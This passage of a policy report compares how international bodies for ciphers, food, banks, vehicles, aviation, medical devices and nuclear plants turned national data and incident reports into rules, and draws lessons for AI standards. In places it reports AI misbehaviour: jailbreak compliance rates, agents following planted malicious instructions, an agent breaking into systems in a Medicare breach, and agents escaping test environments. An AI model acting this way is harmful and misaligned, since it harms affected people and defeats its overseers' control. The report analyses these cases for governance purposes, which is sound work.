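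The two countries with the most advanced models also disagree about whether AI should be governed globally. At the Security Council in September, the American representative opposed global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. Both countries still take part in SC 42, so a technical committee may be the best available place for American and Chinese experts to work on the same draft, provided that they trust each other's evidence.

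### The NSA's two ciphers

SC 27, SC 42's sister committee on security, has already dealt with this kind of distrust. In June 2013 researchers at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published Simon and Speck, two families of fast encryption algorithms designed for small devices with little computing power. The United States later proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight encryption.

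That same month, newspapers began publishing documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Some showed that the agency had worked to influence encryption standards, which strengthened existing suspicions that it had put a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Delegates had already accepted this NSA contribution into an ISO/IEC standard and had reason to regret it.

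Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared the NSA was promoting Simon and Speck because it knew how to break them. Nobody had shown that the NSA could do so. Academic researchers had attacked versions with fewer rounds of scrambling, but had not broken the full ciphers. The NSA withdrew all but the strongest variants, but the committee cancelled the project anyway in April 2018.

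The delegates had reasonable grounds for their position. Even when public analysis finds no weakness in a cipher, its designer may know of one, and the NSA probably had more skill in breaking ciphers than anybody in the room. The original paper also explained little about the reasons for the design choices or how the designers had analysed the ciphers' security. The designers published a longer account in 2017, but some critics found it incomplete, and by then the argument was about the agency's motives.

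If the NSA had published a full design rationale in 2013, including its own attempts to break the ciphers, other experts could have checked it before opinions hardened. An open competition would have helped even more. NIST, also an American agency, chose the widely used AES cipher that way. It invited designs from anywhere and let researchers around the world attack them in public for several years. In 2000 it selected one by two Belgians, so no one had to trust an American design.

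Later in 2018, a different ISO committee, SC 31, included the ciphers in standards for radio-frequency identification tags. SC 31 had different members and was considering a different application, and it accepted the same evidence that the first committee had rejected.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

AI testing has a similar dispute. On 30 September 2025 the US centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The American models generally did better, and the largest differences concerned security:

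- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models.
- Agents based on that model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many narratives of the Chinese Communist Party that CAISI classed as inaccurate or misleading.

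The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Critics of the report, including the open-model developer Eric Hartford, answered that CAISI had found no back door or spyware in DeepSeek's models and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a threat to national security.

The security findings are probably sound in outline. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 harmful prompts on an earlier DeepSeek model, and it blocked none of them. They were also American, but anyone can repeat the work because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, whereas outsiders could not test the NSA's intentions.

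The third finding is much harder to use internationally. It depends on someone deciding which narratives are misleading, and here one government's agency judged a rival government's claims. Even a delegation that agreed with every verdict might not want that method in a standard, because another government could use it with a different list of narratives.

CAISI's stated role adds to the difficulty. When NIST announced the Network's consensus in February 2026, it said CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will advocate for both US interests and "gold-standard measurement science". A foreign reader can't tell from a score which of these aims affected the choice of benchmarks.

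A few changes would have made the evaluation more credible abroad. CAISI could have published its choice of benchmarks before running them, so that nobody could suspect it of keeping only those on which DeepSeek did badly. It could have put the political questions in a separate report and let a few foreign experts inspect the questions in the private benchmarks. Most usefully, it could have asked an institute in a country with less at stake, such as Singapore, to run the jailbreak and hijacking tests on the same model weights, and published both sets of results together. If Singapore had also got a figure near 94%, a Chinese delegate to SC 42 would have had to challenge how the figure was measured rather than which country measured it.

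## How national test data set international rules for food, banks and vehicles

Regulators of food, banks and vehicles were using national measurements to set international rules long before anybody tested AI models. These rules differ in how closely they follow the data and in how many countries apply them.

### Food: safe limits that almost half the voters rejected

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards on behalf of two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). When it considers a limit for a veterinary drug in meat, a panel of independent experts, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), works out how much of the drug people can safely eat and recommends limits. The Commission's member governments then decide whether to adopt those limits.

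This arrangement came under strain over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Much of the evidence came from the drug's maker, Elanco, but governments contributed too. In 2009 the Commission asked JECFA to review new data on residues in pigs, according to FAO. The trade publication eFeedLink (2012) reports that JECFA finished the review in 2010 using data from China. Chinese consumers eat a lot of offal, and some organs hold much more of the drug than muscle does. Limits that were safe for an American diet might therefore not have been safe for a Chinese one, but JECFA kept its limits after the review.

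JECFA started from an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For ractopamine this was one microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for someone who weighs 60 kg. The next step, in simplified form, is to assume that a person eats the very meat-heavy daily diet JECFA uses for veterinary drugs, and that every portion contains as much ractopamine as the limits allow.

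| Food | Assumed daily portion | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Ractopamine eaten (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 300 g | 10 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 100 g | 40 | 4.0 |
| Kidney | 50 g | 90 | 4.5 |
| Fat | 50 g | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 500 g | | 12.0 |

The total is a fifth of the acceptable intake. The real margin is smaller, because the limits cover only ractopamine itself and JECFA must also allow for the substances an animal's body turns it into.

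In 2009, the European Food Safety Authority disputed the acceptable intake used as the starting figure because it came from a study of six human volunteers, which the authority judged too small. Still, eFeedLink reports that 27 regulators worldwide had confirmed that meat from treated animals was safe.

The Commission failed to agree on the limits in 2011, at a session that 136 member countries attended. USTR, the American trade office, blamed politics. The Commission voted in Rome in July 2012. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports 69 votes for the limits, 67 against and seven abstentions. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. Under ISO's two-thirds rule, the limits would have fallen 22 votes short.

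The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) lists the United States, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines among the supporters. The EU led the opposition but had 27 member states at the time, so at least 40 of the votes against came from countries outside the EU.

A Codex limit does not oblige a country to allow a drug. As 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* explains, the Commission sets maximum residues and leaves the authorisation of drugs to others. Several large importers went on refusing the meat:

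- In October 2012 EU ministers deplored the decision and restated the EU's ban on using such growth promoters and on importing meat from treated animals, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012).
- In December 2012 Russia began to demand proof that imported meat was free of ractopamine, and in February 2013 it stopped most imports of American meat.
- China kept its ban. By early 2020 the American meat companies JBS and Tyson had stopped accepting pigs raised on the drug, largely so that they could sell pork there.

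Taiwan went halfway. It accepted ractopamine in beef in 2012 but in imported pork only from 2021.

More residue data would probably not have changed the EU's position. Its ban covers growth promoters as a group, and its ministers objected that Codex had adopted the limits by a two-vote margin instead of by consensus (conclusions reproduced in 3tres3, 2012). The vote did have some value for exporters because it was expected to make bans easier to challenge under world trade rules, according to Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012).

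Separating the science from the decision also suits AI quite well. The UN's scientific panel could report how often AI agents exceed their limits under given conditions, and governments could then debate what rate is acceptable. Before anyone pays for more tests, it would also help to ask sceptical governments which result would change their vote. If none would, the disagreement is about something other than the measurements.

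JECFA assessed the same molecule, ractopamine, in 2004, 2006 and 2010, but an AI developer can replace a model within months. An AI assessment that took six years would describe a product nobody uses any more. AI also has no equivalent of an acceptable daily intake, a single quantity from which experts can calculate a limit.

### Banks: trying a draft rule on real accounts

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks in 28 jurisdictions, which hold about 90% of the world's banking assets according to its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Its best-known standards set how much capital a bank needs, meaning money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. Too little capital leaves banks fragile, and too much may make loans more expensive, so the committee wants to know what a draft rule would do before it sets the final numbers.

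The Basel Committee uses quantitative impact studies to estimate how draft rules would affect banks. Banks apply the draft formulas to their own accounts and send the results to their national supervisors. The supervisors check the data and pass it on to the committee, which publishes totals and averages that don't identify individual banks.

One such study tested the Basel III reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Basel Committee's *Results of the comprehensive quantitative impact study* (December 2010) covers 263 banks in 23 jurisdictions, including 94 large, diversified and internationally active banks. The banks took part voluntarily and in confidence. The new definitions of capital and risk would have cut the large banks' average main capital ratio at the end of 2009 from 11.1% to 5.7%. Together, these banks would have needed about €577 billion more capital to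 reach the new target of 7%.

Digital Insurance's *Basel III Changes Will Cost Banks $770B* reported roughly the same sum in dollars as the cost of the reform. That is misleading, because a bank that raises capital still has the money. The true cost is the extra amount the bank pays to raise money from shareholders instead of lenders, which is far smaller. AI negotiators can expect similar headlines if they publish the results of a trial like this, so they should explain what the largest number in their report means.

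The 2010 report came out after the governors who oversee the committee had settled the main numbers in July and September, though they presumably saw earlier results. A clearer example of data changing a requirement is the older third impact study, which the committee ran for its Basel II rules in 2002 and 2003. Over 350 banks from 43 countries took part, according to Financial Regulation International's *Capital Consultation*. The committee had members from only 13 countries then, so most participating countries had no seat on it.

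Basel II allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. The committee wanted total capital in the banking system to stay about the same. After the study, it decided that capital should cover only unexpected losses, since banks already set money aside for expected ones. When it adjusted the study's data for this decision, the new formulas required too little capital. So the 2004 rules provided for a multiplier, with a best estimate of 1.06. A bank whose model gave a requirement of €100 million against its loans would need €106 million of capital. The committee confirmed the figure in 2006 after further studies, and dropped it in its 2017 reforms.

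The committee could use the data to set the size of the multiplier because it had already chosen the goal of keeping total capital steady. AI committees usually lack such an agreed goal. If they had one, such as "no more unauthorised actions than last year's agents took", they could rely much more on test results to set the numbers.

Basel standards have no legal force until countries write them into their own law. In 2012 the Basel Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to check that they do. The committee's *RCAP* describes three checks: whether members adopt the rules on time, whether their national rules match the standard, and whether banks get consistent results when they apply the rules.

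The third check closely resembles the Network's joint testing exercises. In a study published in 2013, the committee asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of lending to the same borrowers. The banks broadly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. The differences were enough to move some banks' reported capital ratios by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. The banks were all using approved models under a common standard, but that was not enough to make their numbers comparable.

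For the second check, assessors from other member countries compare national rules with the standard and publish a grade. In December 2025 they graded Britain "largely compliant", one notch below the top, on stable funding and on limits to large exposures, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In 2014 they had graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", partly because of concessions on loans to small businesses. The committee can embarrass a member but has no power to fine it, and the EU kept those concessions.

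The United States is the largest member to fall behind on the final Basel III reforms, which were due to take effect from January 2023. American regulators published their latest proposals only on 19 March 2026, with changes to suit the American market, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. Most of the reforms already apply in the EU. Carney (2025), writing for the American Bankers Association, argues that the programme judges form over substance and should give the United States credit for the stricter parts of its rules. The association lobbies for banks, so it has an interest in a more generous grade. But its complaint raises a real choice for anyone designing such checks, between comparing texts clause by clause, which is easier to do consistently, and comparing how safe the banks end up, which requires much more judgement.

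AI committees could copy the Basel practice of trying out a draft sooner than the rest of the method. Before SC 42 votes on the incident standard, national institutes could ask developers to apply the draft to the past year's records and count the reports it would have produced. A draft that would produce 40,000 reports a year, or none, needs changing before publication. Countries outside the Network could also take part, as 30 countries without a seat did in the Basel study.

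Confidentiality would be harder to protect for AI developers than for banks. Readers can learn almost nothing about any one bank from an average over 94 large banks. But only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, and if three took part, each could subtract its own figure and learn the total for its two rivals. Bank supervisors can also demand records that a bank won't volunteer, whereas CAISSI depends on agreements that developers are free to decline. Banks already kept audited accounts in money, but AI developers have no common accounts of agent tasks or failures, so an institute would first have to get them to count the same things.

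### Vehicles: from traffic data to a safety case

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but countries such as China, Japan and the United States take part fully. It began work on automated driving in 2015. Governments and carmakers submitted traffic data, road trial results and test methods, which working groups tried to combine into common rules.

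UN Regulation 157, which WP.29 adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. An approval authority needs to know which crashes such a system should avoid, so the regulation uses a formula to define a "competent and careful" human driver. The formula came from Japan, where the carmakers' association, JAMA, had studied traffic on the country's motorways. JAMA published its method in *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*.

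When another car cuts in from the next lane, the model driver starts to notice once that car drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to reach the brake. At 100 km/h, the driver's own car travels about 32 metres in that time. The driver then brakes hard, but only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding. WP.29 later added a second formula, from European researchers, for a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes more gently.

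Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both formulas on 38 real near-crashes recorded in the United States. They replaced each human driver's braking with the braking each formula produced. With the Japanese formula, the car generally braked later than the human driver had, and it crashed in three cases. With the European formula, it generally braked much earlier than the human driver had, perhaps because the formula overreacted to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues also point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for the numbers in the Japanese formula.

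The comparison is slightly unfair to the Japanese formula because all 38 events were near-crashes, in which the human driver had avoided a collision. A fair sample would also include similar events in which careful drivers crashed. The comparison still shows a risk of basing international rules on national data. A benchmark that looked reasonable to experts in one country entered an international regulation about four years before the first published test of it on near-crashes.

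The new rules, which WP.29 adopted on 24 June 2026, cover fully driverless vehicles and depend less on fixed numbers. An automated system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, treats this driver as a general concept. Each maker has to explain how it applied the concept and allowed for national differences. This avoids putting a wrong number into the rules, but it also lets two makers compare their systems with different drivers.

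Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the central requirement of the rules as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The other main duties support the safety case, and most have a rough counterpart in AI.

| Requirement | What the maker has to do | Nearest thing in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Anthropic's risk report, which METR reviewed |
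| Safety management system | Run audited safety processes over the system's whole life | EN 18286, on quality management |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track and road tests, and show that the test environments are credible | Evaluations by developers and institutes |
| Data storage | Fit a recorder for safety-relevant events | Agent transcripts |
| Reporting in service | Monitor vehicles on the road and report critical and significant occurrences | Voluntary reports of control incidents |

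Track tests mainly check the maker's own evidence. An authority can pick situations from the safety case and see whether the vehicle behaves as the maker claims. There is no standard course that every vehicle must pass. A late amendment also requires makers to document what each simulation tool covers and where it falls short, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). AI evaluators could adopt the same rule for simulated test environments, because many of the failed hacking attempts in the Vancouver exercise showed signs of a faulty environment.

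### One text under two agreements

Countries control vehicle safety in two incompatible ways. In the EU and Japan, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks some of them afterwards and can order recalls. WP.29 put the same technical requirements into two legal instruments, one under each of the treaties it administers. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains the two routes.

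| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| How a country accepts it | It applies to every party that does not object or opt out | Parties vote by consensus, then each starts a national process or explains in writing why it cannot |
| Who vouches for the vehicle | A national authority, whose approval other parties recognise | An authority or the maker, depending on national law |
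| Examples of parties | EU, Japan, Britain | United States, Canada and China, as well as those three |

The arrangement allows for unusual cases such as Australia, which belongs to the 1958 Agreement but doesn't issue approvals. Its delegate thanked the forum for recognising this. Switzerland asked whether the duties on approval authorities would also fall on a country that only receives an approved vehicle, and Britain's delegate replied that they fall only on the authority granting the approval. Without that answer, each receiving country might have felt obliged to assess the vehicle again, which mutual recognition is supposed to prevent.

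The global technical regulation won broad support, including from several governments that agree on little about AI at the General Assembly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, Britain and the United States voted for it, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would take effect within about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives parties to the 1958 Agreement six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The regulation under the 1998 Agreement has been on the UN's register since the vote, but it binds no carmaker until a country writes it into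 national law.

National versions are already diverging. In January China's delegate told GRVA, the WP.29 working party that handles automated vehicles, that China's regulation would follow the draft but add more detailed provisions. In March the American road safety agency, NHTSA, began work on its own performance requirements, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The United States voted for the international rule but may struggle to adopt its central part, the safety case. American law requires vehicle standards to use objective terms and tests, whereas a safety case depends on an assessor finding its argument convincing.

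American crash reports show some of what reporting on vehicles in use can achieve. Companies must tell NHTSA about certain crashes that involve automated systems. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, it received 517 reports about automated driving and 787 about driver assistance. These figures don't show which kind of system is safer, because they don't include the distance driven. NHTSA uses the reports to find individual cases worth pursuing. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up helped lead to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

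In 2025 NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a report for months when they had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but the agency can no longer distinguish a company with no crashes from one that forgot to report. AI regulators know much less about which companies report reliably, so they would do better to require monthly reports even from companies with no incidents.

The feature of the vehicle rules most worth copying for AI is the use of one technical text under two legal systems. A testing standard from SC 42 could support formal conformity assessment in the EU and a company's own declaration in the United States, if it specifies how to test but not who must check compliance. Mutual recognition would take longer. It works for vehicles because the parties to the 1958 Agreement have approval authorities with legal powers and decades of practice, whereas most national AI institutes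 can't approve or forbid anything.

The human benchmark transfers poorly to general-purpose AI models. A self-driving system does one job, on roads and in conditions that its maker has to define, and millions of people do the same job every day. A general-purpose model may both write software and answer medical questions, and no single competent and careful person does both. Developers could still use the benchmark for narrow tasks, such as reading X-rays.

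Vehicle regulators are also starting to face some of the same problems as AI evaluators. Some newer driving systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering. In October Japan asked WP.29's working group to consider whether such systems need their own rules, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The group meets in The Hague from 7 December to begin the next phase of its work, and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

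## How incident reports changed international rules for aviation, medical devices and nuclear plants

Regulators of food, banks and vehicles relied mainly on planned measurements, but new rules in aviation, medical devices and nuclear power often begin with an incident. The person who first reports it rarely knows whether it will lead to a rule change.

Aviation has the most complete process for turning one country's incident report into a rule in many countries. This process runs through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, founded under the 1944 Chicago Convention.

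### Investigating a crash without assigning blame

ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) sets out who must be notified of an accident and who investigates it. The country where the accident happens must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, the operator's home country, and, for all but the smallest planes, ICAO itself. It must send the notice even if some details are missing. That country normally leads the investigation, and the other four can each send a representative. Experts from the airline and the manufacturer can assist as advisers.

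For aircraft over 2,250 kg, the duty to investigate also covers serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable but didn't happen. ICAO notes that accidents and serious incidents differ only in their result.

The sole objective of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, which is sensible because the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes. Courts can still hear cases about an accident, but separately from the investigation. Investigators may not normally release cockpit voice recordings, witness statements or their own analysis for purposes other than the investigation. This gives pilots who talk openly to investigators good protection, but a designated authority, such as a judge, can order disclosure if the benefits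 outweigh the likely harm to this and future investigations.

A separate annex covers information from other sources, such as smaller problems that staff report voluntarily. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians, according to Wei and Heim.

Annex 13 also sets deadlines:

- Within 30 days of an accident, the investigating country sends a preliminary report to the other countries involved and to ICAO.
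- Within 90 days of receiving a safety recommendation, a country must explain what it is doing about it, or why it will do nothing.
- Within 12 months, if possible, the investigating country publishes its final report. If it can't, it must publish a progress statement on each anniversary.

The investigating country also sends ICAO a data report in a common format called ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting). *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (IATA and IFALPA, 2026) lists its main fields, including the date, place, aircraft model, phase of flight and type of event. ICAO says that a team it leads jointly with an aviation safety group develops common definitions. According to aviationreporting.eu, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, now manages the detailed list of codes because European countries use it in their own reporting software.

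Countries can take part and keep their own databases. ICAO lets them fill in an online form, run the European software, or connect their own system to it and translate the codes automatically. AI regulators that already have databases would probably accept the last option most easily.

### How ICAO changes a rule

ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists recommendations from accident reports as one source of new ICAO standards, alongside proposals from governments and industry. An expert group works on the proposal. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission then reviews it, asks member states and industry for comments, and sends a final version to the 36-state Council. The Council adopts it if two-thirds agree, according to an ICAO chart. ICAO estimates that adoption typically takes about two years from the first proposal.

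An adopted change fails only if a majority of member states, now 97 countries, register disapproval within about three months. That had not happened in over 70 years, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A country that won't follow a new standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, at least one month before the standard starts to apply.

The latest change to Annex 13 followed the usual timing. The Council adopted it on 18 March 2024, it took effect on 22 July, and most of it applied from 28 November. The parts on remotely piloted aircraft apply from 26 November 2026.

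An SC 42 standard needs approval from the countries that vote, and it remains voluntary after it is adopted. ICAO, by contrast, can treat silence as consent because its members agreed to this in a treaty, and no comparable treaty exists for AI.

### From flight MH370 to a tracking rule

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators had already asked for studies of whether aircraft should regularly transmit basic flight data, FlightGlobal reported. They later recommended that ICAO and EASA require aircraft over remote areas to send data as soon as an emergency began, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. ICAO had discussed accidents over the high seas at a 2010 conference, Rakobowchuk (2014) reports, but it still had no global tracking standard when MH370 disappeared.

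This time it moved faster:

- **1 May 2014.** Malaysia published a five-page report, which pointed out that two large airliners had now gone missing in five years (DW's *MH370 report released* (2014)). It recommended that ICAO examine the safety benefits of a standard for real-time tracking, according to UN News' *UN agency, Malaysia, convene expert meeting on real-time flight data monitoring*.
- **May 2014.** Governments and airlines agreed at a special meeting that tracking was a near-term priority, and an industry task force began work (ICAO (2014)).
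- **3 February 2015.** Member states recommended a standard under which airlines would track aircraft every 15 minutes (ICAO's *States Recommend New Flight Tracking Performance Standard* (2015)).
- **Late 2015.** The Council adopted the standard, to apply from 8 November 2018 (AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015)).
- **March 2016.** The Council adopted a second rule, under which new aircraft in distress must transmit their location at least once a minute (ICAO (2016)).
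- **1 January 2025.** The second rule finally applied, four years later than planned.

An airliner flying at 900 km/h covers 225 km in 15 minutes. If it reports its position every 15 minutes and could have turned in any direction after its last report, searchers would have to consider a circle of about 159,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greece. With a report every minute, the circle would cover about 700 square kilometres.

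According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Aircraft tracking*, the 15-minute rule is mandatory only for aircraft above 45.5 tonnes flying over oceans. For other aircraft above about 27 tonnes it is a recommendation, although AIN described it as a requirement. The bureau classes the problem as only "partially addressed", because aircraft built before 2024 don't need the one-minute equipment and will keep flying for decades. Some airlines already track their aircraft more often than the rule requires.

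Airlines could meet the first rule with any technology they chose, including equipment they already had, but the second required new equipment on production lines. According to comments in Aviation Today (2020), Airbus and Boeing both resisted the original deadline and wanted two to three more years. ICAO surveyed manufacturers' and airlines' readiness, then moved the date from 2021 to 2023. An ICAO bulletin explains that the pandemic delayed it again. EASA (2022) proposed moving the EU's deadline to match. In 2024, Boeing told the Australian bureau that it was still getting its system certified.

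Nobody knows why MH370 disappeared, and tracking might not have saved anyone on board. The tracking rule deals with the search, which investigators could assess without the wreckage. The same should be possible for AI. OpenAI took weeks to notice that its agent had caused the Medicare breach, and a monitoring rule could address that delay even if nobody ever explained why the agent broke in.

### Common codes for faulty medical devices

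Medical device regulators began with the narrower problem that each of them described faults in its own words. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the United States, the EU, China and Japan, agreed on a common set of codes in seven parts and published it in stages from 2017. In the invented example below, a hospital pump gives a patient too much of a drug.

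| Part | What the code describes | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The device problem | It delivered too much |
| B | The type of investigation | The maker tested the returned pump |
| C | What the investigation found | A software error |
| D | The conclusion about the cause | The design was at fault |
| E | The patient's signs and symptoms | Low blood pressure |
| F | The effect on the patient's health | A longer hospital stay |
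| G | The component involved | The control software |

A hospital or manufacturer can record the problem and the harm immediately and add the cause months later. AI incident reports also need to record the cause separately from the problem and the harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept its own code numbers but matched them to the IMDRF's. Manufacturers enter the FDA codes on the agency's Form 3500A. The EU put the IMDRF codes into the incident form that manufacturers have had to use since January 2020. A pump maker can therefore report the same fault with equivalent codes on both forms.

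There is much less evidence that the resulting data are comparable. Two countries can share a code list while their staff choose different codes for the same event. A direct test would measure how often coders in several countries agree on the same 200 reports, but no large test of this kind seems to have been published. Other fields on these forms have been unreliable. In 2021, researchers who reread American device reports found many in which the patient had died but the reporter had classed the event as an injury or a malfunction. Coders can also choose "insufficient information", which doesn't help anyone find a pattern. Since countries still have different rules about what to report, their totals can't be compared directly even if everyone codes perfectly.

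Device reports can change a design standard even when there are too few to show how common a mistake is, because a single report can show how it happened and how to prevent it. Hospital staff occasionally connected a feeding tube to a line into a patient's vein, because the same connectors fitted both. In April 2006 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, described nine cases of misconnected tubes, eight of them fatal. The ISO 80369 series of standards, whose first part came out in 2010, now specifies different connectors for different uses, so that the wrong ones are much harder to join. The part on feeding tubes came out in 2016.

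### Two nuclear systems with different purposes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run a confidential database of events at nuclear power plants, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). In 1990, they created a public severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES).

| | IRS | INES |
|---|---|---|
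| Main readers | Regulators and plant operators | The public and journalists |
| Content | A description of the event, its causes and the lessons | One level, from 0 to 7 |
| Access | Restricted, with anonymised summaries published later | Public |
| Purpose | To prevent the same problem at other plants | To show quickly how serious an event is |

The IRS usually receives fewer than 100 reports a year. Countries choose events that others could learn from, so the number of reports doesn't measure how safe a country's plants are. Because the reports are confidential, countries can describe a design weakness more frankly before everyone has fixed it. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA also has separate systems for research reactors and for plants that make or process nuclear fuel.

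A Swedish case shows the kind of lesson such a system can spread. In July 1992, steam from an open valve at the Barsebäck plant tore insulation off nearby pipes. The debris partly blocked the strainers that protect the emergency cooling pumps, much sooner than the plant's safety analysis had assumed. Sweden shut five reactors of similar design until their operators had dealt with the problem. Regulators elsewhere found that their own plants relied on similar assumptions, and many operators fitted larger strainers. Engineers in other countries could use a description of the blocked strainers to look for the same problem in their own plants, which a severity rating alone would not have let them do.

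INES is a good way to tell the public that an event was minor, but it is a poor basis for statistics. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below, so adding up levels gives misleading totals. If country X has ten events at level 1 and country Y has one at level 5, the totals are 10 for X and 5 for Y. Yet Y's event is meant to be about 10,000 times as severe as each of X's events, and about 1,000 times as severe as all ten combined.

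The scale also combines ratings for harm to people, damage to barriers against radiation and weakened safety systems by taking the highest of the three. An event that affects only the safety systems can't be rated above 3. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the coolant. No harmful release followed, so the event was rated 3, although the plant had come close to a serious accident.

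Ratings can also change as people learn more. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then at 5, and finally at 7, a month after the accident began. Because INES is logarithmic, the first rating understated the accident's severity by a factor of about 1,000. Serious events are rare, and countries differ in how many minor ones they publish. The IAEA advises against using INES to compare countries' safety.

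AI agencies will face the same choice, because NIST, NSA and CISA have left severity scores for control incidents to future work. A single public score may well be useful, but it should not replace the description of the incident. An agent that escapes a test environment and harms nobody could get a low score even if its escape method would work almost anywhere.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

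A common format is the easiest of these conditions for AI to meet. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) reports that the two main public databases of AI incidents classify harm differently, which makes their entries hard to compare. The draft standard ISO/IEC 25870 should help. However, SC 42 usually revises a standard every five years, and new kinds of AI failure appear much faster than that. The IMDRF, by comparison, updates its codes about once a year. The standard could set the fields and leave the list of codes to a smaller body that can update it every few months.

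AI is further from having independent investigations. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents, but Wei and Heim observe that AI incident investigation is still immature. Developers now largely investigate themselves, sometimes with an outside reviewer, such as METR, working on terms the developer has accepted.

If AI had an equivalent of Annex 13, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, assuming an incident is treated as happening where the victim's system is located. The United States would have sent a representative, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. The investigators would also have had a right to unrestricted access to all available evidence without delay, as Annex 13 requires. This access matters more than the number of companies in the industry. Airbus and Boeing build most large airliners, but the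 country investigating a crash normally takes control of the wreckage and the flight recorders, whereas the most important record of an AI incident stays on the developer's computers.

Protecting the log of an AI agent's actions from the courts, as Annex 13 protects cockpit voice recordings, could leave a victim without good evidence of what the agent did. A possible compromise is to follow Annex 13's list of protected records, which includes witness statements and investigators' analysis but not raw flight data. AI investigators could similarly protect what a developer's staff tell them while leaving the log available to a court.

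AI failures are harder to reproduce than mechanical faults because models' outputs vary, but investigators can rerun an AI incident, unlike a plane crash. An experiment like Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 transcripts can identify a contributing factor even if no single run matches the original. Such experiments require the exact model, its tools and a copy of the test environment, and usually only the developer has all three. A rule to preserve evidence should therefore cover the model version, tools and test environment as well as the transcript, particularly for experimental models that a company may soon delete.

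No AI standards body is required to answer recommendations from incident investigations. SC 42 must respond to national comments on a draft, but an investigator who finds a gap in a published standard has no right to a reply. The committee could adopt something like the 90-day rule without a treaty if it agreed to publish each recommendation with its own response.

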